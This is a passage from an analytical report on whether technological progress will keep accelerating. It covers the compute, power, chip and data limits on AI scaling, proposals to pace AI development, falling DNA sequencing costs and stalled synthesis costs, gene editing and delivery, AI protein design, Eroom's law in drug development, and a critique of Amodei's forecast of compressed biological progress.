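The *International AI Safety Report* looks more optimistic, but it considers a shorter period. Bengio and colleagues find that exponential growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency is technically feasible until around 2030. They cite forecasts that the largest training runs could grow another 125-fold by then, equivalent to growing fivefold a year for three years, without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. They also warn that companies may cut investment sharply if AI doesn't earn enough, and note that training the largest models already costs about $500 million.

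These findings are compatible with a slowdown around 2030. Bengio and colleagues mainly consider whether engineers could build the necessary systems, while Nesov and Epoch AI consider whether anyone would pay for them. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether energy, chip production, investment and data can keep pace after 2030, or whether researchers will find ways to use less of them.

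### Power and chip supply

Electricity becomes a limit at about the same time as money. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. If capacity tripled five more times, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts, nearly as much as the whole United States uses on average.

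OpenAI plans to grow more slowly. Its goal of 30 gigawatts by 2030, which 龙 reports, implies that its power capacity will grow 74% a year if it reaches the goal at the end of that year. If its chips also become 40% more efficient each year, its compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year, down from about fourfold in 2024 and 2025.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and that the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts by connecting data centres in several regions. They cite a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the experts' median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. But Anthropic has signed deals for at least 14.8 gigawatts, and adding OpenAI's goal brings the total to about 45 gigawatts. If the two companies ran all of this capacity constantly,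 they would use the equivalent of about 9% of current American electricity consumption. Some of their data centres will be abroad, however, and Anthropic may not use all the capacity it has reserved.

Companies may also fail to build everything they plan. 龙 lists problems with sites, grid connections, permits, parts and opposition from local governments. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft recently cut its expected investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies that need one in late 2028 have to start building it in 2026.

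The supply of AI chips is growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to that rate.

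OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. They had about 15% to 20% of the total in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about 15% of today's world output.

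Demand is not yet limiting the growth of AI. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Chipmakers have responded by increasing supply. Between the second and third quarters, Broadcom raised its shipments of Google's AI chips by about 65%, and because the newer chips were more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. Such increases are easiest while factories can switch capacity from other products to AI chips. One of Nesov's commenters estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production. Once AI uses most of it, further growth will require new factories, which take three to five years to build.

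Companies can also get more from each chip. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Text and other data

Larger models need more training data. Pretraining takes about six operations for every token and every parameter, one of the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is therefore:

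C = 6 × N × D

Nesov estimates that models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token may do best with about 240 training tokens per active parameter. Substituting D/240 for N gives D = √(40C). The data needed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times as much compute takes ten times as much data.

A run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would need about 190 trillion tokens if all the compute went into pretraining. The $140 billion system that Nesov imagines for 2028 could do a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would need 1,400 trillion tokens.

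The supply of good text is limited. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet has about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Some developers have disclosed datasets of up to 40 trillion tokens, which presumably include lower-quality, private or computer-generated text. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Experiments suggest that doing so up to five times works almost as well as using new text, and that up to 15 times is still somewhat useful. Five passes through 40 trillion tokens would be just about enough for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size. The run Nesov imagines for 2028 would need 14 passes through 100 trillion tokens. On this estimate, human text would run short within a few years, at about the same time as money and power.

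Training can continue after that, but each increase in compute will bring smaller gains. Video could provide another 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens. But a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph of text, and developers don't yet know how to get models to learn as much from video.

Developers can also have models write new training data. This works best where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt millions of problems and train on the correct solutions. In creative writing or strategic planning, nobody can check so many answers automatically, and errors may accumulate from one generation of models to the next. Nesov doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning on checkable problems would teach models much that they hadn't already learned in pretraining. AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 make that doubt hard to maintain for mathematics,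 but they don't show how well the method works where answers are hard to check.

A shortage of data would matter a great deal if data have driven most past progress. In Patel and Han's experiment, the 12-fold efficiency gain from better data was more than three times the gain from better model design. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, researchers were collecting text from the entire web and training other models to select the most useful parts. Researchers can't gain much more from either step, because they already collect from the whole web and can filter it only so far.

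But these results may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han trained very small ones, which have little room for useless text and so benefit most from careful filtering. A large model can absorb far more text, and strict filtering would force it to train on the same text dozens of times. Patel and Han tested their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. These tests also couldn't measure what may be the main benefit of better model design, which is making very large runs possible. Without some of these improvements, such runs would become unstable or run out of memory.

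Patel and Han didn't test computer-generated data. They say pretraining progress will stall if such data help only a little, but that they have no particular reason to expect this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent gains in pretraining loss suggest both companies have found some way around the shortage, at least for now. AI could also speed up the search for better data, since AI agents can test datasets by themselves.

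The shortage also depends on how inefficiently models learn. People become fluent after hearing and reading fewer than a billion words, and the largest datasets contain tens of thousands of times as many. A method that learned even a hundredth as efficiently as people do would make the existing text last much longer, but nobody knows when researchers will find one.

### Deliberate limits

People could also decide to stop AI progress before money or discoveries run out. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents worry about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it hasn't become law.

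Local votes mostly affect where companies build. A company that can't build in one town can try another or, as Mokyr would expect, go abroad. Moving still takes time, and if enough places refuse, projects will take longer to complete. A national ban would have a larger effect, especially in the United States, where companies develop most frontier models. It could last for decades only if other countries adopted similar rules or were too far behind to take over.

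Some people at AI companies also want to be able to slow down, and Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss are one way to do it. The AI Futures Project, a research group outside the companies, made a more detailed proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Every developer would record what it uses its chips for and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Developers would then use at most 15% of their compute to make models more capable, and the rest for customers, safety research and other purposes.

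In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities. The cap would cut this to about a quarter of that level. But if the company's total compute quadrupled every year, its capabilities research would return to its earlier level after about a year. Larsen and Dean also estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would cause a delay of about one year, and they want governments to use that time to agree on stronger rules. They admit that it is hard to define which work improves capabilities, since some safety research also improves them.

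To hold progress back for decades, a cap of this kind would have to get stricter every year or limit total compute. Even then, researchers could keep finding better algorithms that let developers do more with the compute they were allowed.

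## Reading, writing and editing DNA

Biotechnology's main tools have improved at very different speeds. DNA is a chain of four chemical bases, written A, C, G and T, and a human genome has about 3 billion of them. Sequencing reads the order of the bases in a sample, synthesis makes a piece of DNA with a chosen order, and gene editing changes the DNA in living cells. Synthesizing a base cost about 400 times as much as sequencing one in 2001, and more than five million times as much by 2026. Editing has no comparable price, so researchers judge it by which changes they can make and in which cells.

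Reading DNA improved fastest because it only has to produce information. Machines read hundreds of millions of short fragments at once, and single errors matter little because the machines read each position many times. A company that writes DNA has to deliver a physical molecule with every base in the right place. Gene editing is even harder to improve quickly because it has to work inside a living body, and researchers may need years to find out whether a change was safe.

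### The cost of sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded from 2001 to 2022. As Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, the price of a genome in this series is a calculation:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each position. In October 2007, sequencing a million bases cost $397 and the institute assumed sixfold coverage, which gives $7.1 million for a genome. The centres then switched to machines that read shorter fragments, which are harder to place, so from April 2008 the institute assumed 30-fold coverage. The cost of a genome still fell sharply, even though each one now took five times as much sequencing.

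| Period | Cost per genome | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,700 to $4,200 | 4 years |
| April to October 2015 | $4,200 to $1,200 | 3 months |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,200 to about $500 | About 5 years |

A single exponential drawn from the first point to the last would halve the cost every 14 months, which doesn't match any of these periods. Two S-curves, one for each sequencing method, fit better. Until 2007 the centres used a method Frederick Sanger had developed in the 1970s and ran DNA fragments through thin tubes. Costs halved every 15 months until mid-2004 but only every 31 months over the next three years, so the decline was already slowing before new machines replaced this method. The new machines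 read millions of fragments side by side on a surface, and their costs also fell quickly at first and then slowly.

The drop in 2015 is an exception to this pattern. It came when Illumina, the dominant maker of sequencing machines, released a system that ran many machines in parallel with largely unchanged chemistry, rather than from a new method. In 2014 the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson wrote on synthesis.cc that prices were flat mainly because Illumina lacked competition and so had no reason to charge less. If he was right, part of the plateau had a commercial cause, and a forecaster who took it for a technical limit would have been proved wrong within two years.

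The series has other weaknesses. Its early figures are estimates for a hypothetical human genome, because until 2009 most of the DNA the centres read wasn't human. The institute's estimate for October 2005 was $13.8 million, but the dog genome, which is about as large as ours and was published that year, cost around $30 million to sequence.

### The price of a genome in 2025 and 2026

Ultima Genomics has since emerged as a serious competitor. It entered the market with a $100 genome, according to its commercial chief in The Scientist's *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*. In February 2025 it cut its price by 20%, "enabling the $80 genome" (Ultima Genomics, 2025), and in October 2026 it announced a $60 genome (Ultima Genomics, 2026). Going from $80 to $60 in 20 months means halving about every four years, so competition has lowered the price, but the price is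 not falling as fast as it did in 2008.

These prices aren't comparable with the NHGRI series, which includes labour, equipment and overheads. The 2025 price was $0.24 per million reads (a read is one sequenced fragment), so $80 buys about 330 million reads. At around 300 bases each, they cover a genome about 33 times. The $80 therefore pays only for the reads, not for preparing samples or buying the machine. The trade site Simplify also asks whether laboratories will save as much with the $60 genome once they include the rest of the work.

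The machine's share of the cost depends on how much a laboratory uses it. Ultima Genomics' newest machines start at $850,000, and the smaller model can read 30,000 genomes a year. Spread over three years, that price adds about $9 to the cost of each genome at full capacity, but about $280 for a laboratory that reads 1,000 a year.

Some customers get very low prices. The University of Minnesota sequenced about 900 human genomes on an Ultima machine in 2025 for the "same cost as" a genotyping array, an older test that checks only selected positions in the genome. The accuracy of Ultima's machines is disputed. Illumina, a competitor, reported that Ultima's accuracy figures leave out 4.2% of the genome.

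Patients pay much more than laboratories for a genome. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade genomes for $599, ten times Ultima's price in October. Clinical work has to meet higher standards than research, and someone has to interpret the result, a cost that NHGRI also left out of its series.

### Where synthesis stalled

Carlson has also collected prices for DNA synthesis since 2000. According to Carlson (2022), a synthetic gene cost $25 a base in 1999 and $0.15 in 2014, so the price halved about every two years, as in Moore's law. His last figure is $0.02 a base, for 2017.

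Since then, prices have not fallen further and may have risen. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) lists advertised prices from four suppliers in August 2026, ranging from $0.07 to $0.15 a base with a median of $0.11. The median is only about a quarter below Carlson's price for 2014. Elegen (2026) called its prices "industry-leading" when it cut them to as little as $0.07 in January. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, also finds that prices have been flat or rising since 2020. Carlson notes that synthesis companies have often sold DNA below cost and that many went bankrupt, so the 2017 figure may have been unusually low.

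Carlson has an economic explanation for why DNA synthesis is a hard business. A better computer needs more transistors, so chipmakers sell more of them with every generation. A drug company needs synthetic DNA mainly while it is testing designs. Once it has the right gene, cells can copy it, and one molecule may lead to billions of dollars of products without the company ordering more DNA. Demand for synthetic DNA grew, but prices fell about as fast, so the industry's total revenue hardly changed in a decade. Synthesis companies therefore couldn't pay for ever more research out of rising sales, as chipmakers could.

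Carlson thinks data storage could change this, because customers have to buy new bases for every file they store in DNA. But *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage* puts the cost of writing a terabyte at $70 million or more. Even if that fell a million-fold, to $70, DNA would still cost more than hard disks.

### Why long DNA is hard to write

Most synthetic DNA still comes from a chemical method first reported in 1981. The method adds one base at a time, and at each step some strands fail. If a share p of the strands succeeds at each step, a share pⁿ is complete after n steps. *Evolving a terminal deoxynucleotidyl transferase for commercial enzymatic DNA synthesis* reports that four decades of improvement have raised p to at least 99.5%.

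| Length in bases | Complete strands at 99% per step | At 99.5% | At 99.95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30% | 55% | 94% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 61% |

To double a strand's length at the same yield, chemists have to halve the failure rate. They rarely make strands longer than about 200 bases, so companies build genes by joining short strands and then checking the result for errors. However, *Long oligos* describes genes of up to 1,728 bases that researchers made chemically in one piece.

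Newer methods use enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and avoid the harsh chemicals that damage long strands. In July 2024 Ansa Biotechnologies began selling sequences of up to 600 bases made in one piece with enzymes. In October 2025 Ansa Biotechnologies (2025) launched a 50,000-base product with delivery in 25 days or less. Building strands one base at a time, which SynBioBeta credits for the company's long products, can only be part of the explanation, because Ansa used a new technique for joining pieces when it extended its range to 5,000 bases in late 2024. Enzymes have made the pieces about three times as long as usual, which is useful but still far from being able to print a chromosome.

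Reading DNA doesn't have this problem, because a computer puts the fragments in order. Reading each base six times on average reduced the error rate from one in 100 bases in the individual fragments to about one in 10,000 in the assembled genome. Synthesis can't average away errors in this way, because the customer receives a physical molecule rather than a consensus sequence.

### From gene transfer to prime editing

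Modern biotechnology began about half a century ago with recombinant DNA, or DNA joined from different organisms (Stanford University, 2025). Doctors began the first approved gene therapy trial in 1990, using a virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. They couldn't control where the gene ended up in the patient's DNA. In trials in France and Britain that started around 2000, several children with an immune disorder developed leukaemia because the new gene had landed next to one that promotes cancer.

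Later tools cut DNA at a chosen place, but at first scientists had to engineer a new protein for every target. CRISPR, which Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues turned into an editing tool in 2012, removed most of that work. It uses a short piece of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, to guide a cutting protein to the matching sequence. To change the target, researchers only need to change the RNA. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, so CRISPR is better at switching genes off than at correcting them.

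David Liu's group at the Broad Institute developed two more precise tools. Base editing, from 2016, converts one base into another without cutting both strands. Standard base editors can make four of the 12 possible substitutions. Prime editing, from 2019, can make all 12, as well as small insertions and deletions. Liu's group estimated that it could in principle correct up to 89% of known disease-causing variants.

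This sequence looks like rapid progress, but it has no obvious growth rate. Each tool made new kinds of change possible, and prime editing already covers most of the small changes. A successor has limited room to widen the range further, although researchers still need to make edits more efficient and avoid changes in the wrong place. They also want to insert whole genes safely, so that one treatment could work for patients with different mutations in the same gene.

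### The first personalised treatment

In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, the first of three doses of a base editor made for him alone. He was born with CPS1 deficiency, which stops the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood and kills about half of the infants who have the severe form. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and their colleagues designed, tested and manufactured the treatment within about six months, and described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that May.

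He could then eat more protein, and his doctors halved the dose of one of his medicines, though he still needed medication. They considered a liver biopsy too risky, so they couldn't measure how many cells the treatment had corrected. The case is strong evidence that a team can make a personalised editor quickly, but much weaker evidence of how well such treatments work in general, because it involved one patient with a short follow-up.

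The speed came partly from reusing parts. A base editor for a different mutation can use the same protein and fatty particles, but needs a new guide of about 20 bases. This works best for other liver diseases, because the particles carry the editor to the liver.

### Getting the editor to the right cells

Delivery is now one of the main limits on gene editing. When doctors inject gene editors into the blood inside fatty particles, the liver absorbs most of the particles. Many early injected treatments therefore target the liver, including an experimental one from CRISPR Therapeutics that switches off a gene involved in controlling blood fats. The company published results from 15 people in November 2025. One infusion at the highest dose cut LDL cholesterol by about half on average.

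Doctors can avoid this problem in blood diseases by taking blood stem cells out of the patient, editing them in a laboratory and putting them back, which they can't do with a brain or a heart. Casgevy, the CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease that regulators first approved in 2023, works this way. Patients need chemotherapy first to make room for the edited cells.

Viruses can reach some other tissues, but the type that gene therapists use most holds only about 4,700 bases. The gene for the usual CRISPR protein takes up about 4,100 of them, and the genes for base and prime editors are too big to fit, so researchers have to split them between two viruses. The immune system also learns to recognise the virus, which usually rules out a second dose. KJ could receive three doses because his treatment used fatty particles instead.

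Delivery is also harder for some diseases than for others. A liver that can't clear ammonia may improve when a modest share of its cells work, but a treatment that tried to repair every cancer cell could fail if it missed a few. Safety is another constraint. In October 2025 Intellia paused two late-stage trials of a liver-directed CRISPR treatment after a patient developed severe liver damage, and the patient later died.

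Better editors and cheaper DNA don't solve these delivery problems. Researchers may need a different carrier for each tissue, and they would have to test each one in animals and people. Delivery is therefore more likely to improve in occasional steps, one organ at a time, than along a smooth exponential curve.

### Designing proteins with AI

AI has made it much easier to decide what DNA to write. Proteins are chains of amino acids, each encoded by three bases of DNA. A common design task is to invent a protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus or a cancer cell. Earlier methods often required thousands of attempts. In 2023, David Baker's group at the University of Washington tested binders designed with its AI model RFdiffusion and reported that 19% worked, about 100 times the rate of its previous method.

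Results since then have varied widely with the target. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo had success rates between 9% and 88% on seven targets in 2024 and failed on an eighth. BindCraft, which an academic team published in 2025, averaged 46% over 12 targets. Surprisingly, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models, which were built for language and code, could also design proteins. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, and specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. That rate is lower than the best results from specialised tools, but the comparison is rough because the targets differed.

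Higher success rates can make up for expensive DNA. A small binder of 100 amino acids takes 300 bases, which cost about $33 at the 2026 median price. Finding a binder takes about $33,000 of DNA if one design in a thousand works, but only about $300 if 11% work. AI has cut the DNA needed per success by a factor of about 100 while the price per base has not changed. But an 11% success rate can rise only another ninefold, and binding is only the first requirement for a drug.

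Larger proteins cost more to test. According to McCarty, one with 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 bases of DNA, which cost hundreds of dollars. Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026) describes a recent case in which AI agents at Anthropic found CRISPR-like patterns in genomes and predicted that some nearby proteins copy RNA into DNA. Ginkgo, a company that runs automated laboratories, tested the predictions and confirmed several. The experiment cost $14,000 at catalogue prices. The blog's author, who works at Ginkgo, says DNA synthesis was a major part of that and calls it "still too expensive (and too slow!)".

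### What DNA models can predict

Other AI models learn from DNA itself. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, released in 2025, on 9.3 trillion bases from across the tree of life. It learned to predict the next base, as a language model predicts the next word. To judge a mutation, researchers compare the probabilities the model gives the sequence with and without it. A mutation that lowers the probability is more likely to be harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations. Evo 2 distinguished harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy.

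The model can also generate new sequences as long as a small genome, but a sequence that looks natural may not work in a cell. When Arc researchers used Evo models to design viruses that infect only bacteria, 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. Evo 2's developers deliberately left out of the training data any viruses that infect people, animals or plants, so the model predicts those poorly.

Predicting what a change will do to a whole organism is much harder than spotting a broken gene. McCarty writes that when scientists deleted Akt1, an important gene, in mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the rest appeared entirely normal, probably because related proteins compensated. He adds that nobody can reliably predict, without trying it, whether a plant gene will even produce a working protein in bacteria. Cheap sequencing provides plenty of genomes for training models but few measurements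 of what each change does, because those require experiments.

### How far costs can still fall

Synthesis has the most room to improve. Short strands made in tiny volumes on chips reportedly cost between $0.00001 and $0.001 a base, according to synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*. That is 100 to 10,000 times less than the median price per base of a gene, which suggests that most of the price now pays for joining, checking and copying the strands. Those steps can get cheaper too. The review *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* cites methods that make hundreds to thousands of genes at once for under $2 each. For a gene of 1,000 bases, that is under $0.002 a base, about 50 times less than the median.

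| | Price in 2026 | Plausible further fall | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads for one genome | $60 | Unclear | Saves at most 10% of a $599 clinical genome |
| Synthetic gene, per base | $0.11 | 50-fold with methods already shown | Many more designs tested per dollar |
| DNA per successful small binder | About $300 | Ninefold from better design, more from cheaper DNA | Small next to the cost of developing a drug |

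If the price of genes started halving every two years again, it would fall 50-fold in about 11 years. Writing 3 billion bases, as many as in a human genome, would then cost about $6 million instead of $330 million, not including the cost of joining them into chromosomes. Nothing in the chemistry prevents this, but demand for DNA has to be large enough to pay for the research. AI design could create that demand if laboratories respond to better models by testing more proteins, but it could also reduce demand by making fewer tests necessary.

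Cheaper sequencing still helps projects that read a lot of DNA. A study of a million people would save $54 million if the price of reads fell from $60 to $6 per person. Doctors who compare a tumour with healthy tissue may also want 90-fold coverage or more. But for an individual patient, the price of reading DNA hardly matters now. The gene-editing therapy Casgevy has a US list price of $2.2 million, so sequencing the patient's genome for $599 would add less than 0.03% to the bill.

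## Whether better biological tools produce more treatments

Biologists' tools have improved greatly since 1950, but new drugs have become much more expensive to develop. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, and drug candidates are more likely to fail in trials today than in the 1970s.

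### Eroom's law and its causes

In a 2012 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration per dollar of research had fallen about 80-fold since 1950. They named this trend Eroom's law. Because drugs are approved years after the research money is spent, they repeated the calculation with a five-year delay, which made little difference.

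They proposed four causes. One is the "better than the Beatles" problem, so called because new songs would struggle to sell if every Beatles record were free and nobody tired of them. Old drugs become cheap generics when their patents expire, and a new drug for stomach ulcers or high blood pressure has to beat them. A second cause is that regulators have become more cautious, adding requirements after each safety scandal and seldom removing any. For example, after thalidomide caused birth defects, a 1962 American law required companies to prove that new drugs work. Some of the decline therefore came from requiring better evidence.

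The other two causes come from the companies themselves. Successful drugs were so profitable that companies kept adding staff and projects in the hope of being first. They also put too much faith in basic research and brute force, expecting that testing enough molecules against a single protein would produce better drugs than earlier researchers had found by testing fewer compounds in animals and patients.

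Better tools can't solve most of these problems. Even with AI, new drugs still have to compete with old ones, regulators are still cautious, and a company with cheaper tools can still spend the savings on more projects. The exception is the reliance on brute force, which AI could reduce or increase depending on what researchers use it for.

### The recovery since 2010

The number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010. Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported in 2020 that it had begun to rise. They credited better knowledge of disease biology, especially from genetics, as well as more work on rare diseases and a more receptive regulator. Molecule, a company that finances biotechnology research, notes that the 2012 paper included speculation that the law would not hold in the following years.

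The number of new drugs per research dollar has recovered, but only slightly. The FDA's drug centre approved an average of 22 new drugs a year from 2006 to 2010 and 49 a year from 2019 to 2023. Between those periods, average research spending by members of PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade group, rose from about $47 billion to about $95 billion a year, a 1.6-fold increase after inflation. New drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar therefore rose by about 40% in 13 years, whereas the earlier trend of halving every nine years would have cut them by almost two-thirds. At the recent rate of improvement, the industry would need about 170 years to make up the 80-fold loss.

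FDA approvals of new drugs have stayed high. The agency's drug centre approved 46 in 2025, and Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counts 22 new therapies in the third quarter of 2026, the busiest quarter of the year so far. Recent AI models can't have contributed much to these approvals, because most of the drugs entered development years before the models existed. More than half of the new drugs approved in 2023 and 2024 were for rare diseases, and such drugs can often be tested in smaller trials. The industry can therefore produce more drugs per dollar without getting better at treating common diseases.

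### Why better tests matter more than more tests

Scannell and Bosley think the main problem is that laboratory tests are poor at predicting what will happen in people. They measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation, ρ (rho), between drug candidates' results in the test and in people. A ρ of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and a ρ of 0 means it is useless.

In this model, candidates' test scores and their results in people both follow normal distributions. If we measure both in standard deviations above the mean, a candidate's expected result in people is its test score times ρ, the correlation between the two. The top thousandth of candidates have an average test score of 3.4, so if ρ is 0.5, their average result in people is only 1.7. The table shows how this result changes with more candidates or a better test.

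| Share of candidates chosen | Average human result if ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.6 | If ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Testing ten times as many candidates for each one chosen raises the average from 1.7 to 2.0. Increasing ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it as much without extra tests, and increasing ρ to 0.7 raises it more than testing a hundred times as many candidates. A company that made its tests ten times cheaper, and so ran ten times as many, would gain almost nothing if ρ fell by 0.1.

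Scannell and Bosley give an example in which a tenth of all candidates are good enough to succeed, and each test passes the top-scoring tenth. A company has to screen 14 candidates for every success with one test whose ρ is 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. The single test also lets through a smaller share of failures than either combination.

They suggest that predictive validity has fallen because good tests are used less once they have led to good drugs. An antibiotic that kills bacteria in a dish often kills them in a patient too, so researchers found many good antibiotics, and companies then had less reason to look for more. Diseases such as Alzheimer's, which mice don't naturally get, remain hard to treat partly because nobody has a good test for them. If this explanation is right, the average quality of the tests in use falls even if no individual test gets worse.

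This claim is more specific than saying that researchers have already found the easiest treatments, but it is hard to check. Companies rarely test a drug in people after it fails in the laboratory, so they can't measure ρ directly. The best support comes from human genetics. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs whose targets have genetic evidence are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as drugs whose targets don't.

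Cheap sequencing has helped most where it provided this kind of evidence. In 2006 researchers reported that people born with a faulty copy of the gene PCSK9 had low cholesterol and much less heart disease, which suggested that blocking the PCSK9 protein would be effective and safe. Regulators approved the first injected antibodies against it in 2015, and Brooks lists enlicitide, a pill that also blocks PCSK9, among the approvals for the third quarter of 2026. Even with this unusually good evidence, it took nine years to produce an injection and twenty to produce a pill.

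In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell argues that AI trained on data from poor biological models will make the same mistakes faster. In an essay for the OECD, he expected AI to have only a modest effect on drug discovery in the near term. That forecast rests largely on research from 2021, before today's AI models, but his argument about data quality doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

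### The compressed century

The best-known case for much faster progress is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic. Amodei predicts that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Besides analysing data, it would design experiments and direct robots or people to carry them out.

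Amodei estimates that over half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, typically a tool such as CRISPR or mRNA vaccines. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei therefore thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, especially as most of the discoveries don't depend on each other.

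He lists five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data
- complexity that makes some systems unpredictable
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

He expects these limits to matter most at first, before AI finds ways around many of them. They also make him doubt that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, since some experiments have to follow others.

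The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers realised only in 2005 that the sequences bacteria store between CRISPR repeats match viral DNA, and they needed large databases of sequenced genomes to notice. More intelligence in 1990 would not have supplied those genomes. Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in 2023, 11 years after the editing tool appeared. If AI invented ten such tools over the next five years and each took as long to yield an approved treatment, none would do so within Amodei's decade.

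Some of his predictions also exceed what a century of progress at the current pace would bring. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and that AI could reduce them by 95% or more. At 2% a year, a 95% reduction would take about 148 years, and a century would bring an 87% reduction.

### Can trials be short?

Amodei answers the most obvious objection, that clinical trials take years, by arguing that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics support him. Suppose half of the patients in a trial take a new drug, and their risk of death is h times that of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial has to continue until about this many patients have died:

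31.4 / (ln h)²

A trial must record about 2,800 deaths to show that a drug cuts the risk of death by 10%, 630 if the drug cuts it by 20%, and 65 if the drug halves it. A trial of a very good drug can therefore be much smaller or shorter.

Rare side effects are just as hard to find when a treatment has a strong benefit. Researchers have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Some harms also take years to appear, like the leukaemias in early gene therapy trials.

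The mRNA vaccines for COVID took only nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. But the vaccines had unusual advantages: researchers had already studied related coronaviruses for years, governments paid for manufacturing in advance, and so many people were catching the disease that trials quickly had enough cases to compare. A treatment meant to prevent dementia 15 years later has none of these advantages.

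### Cells, ageing and the limits of thinking faster

McCarty, replying to Amodei, argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which most experiments in molecular biology require, can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day, so growing a million from a single cell takes 20 doublings, or about 20 days, however skilled the researcher is.

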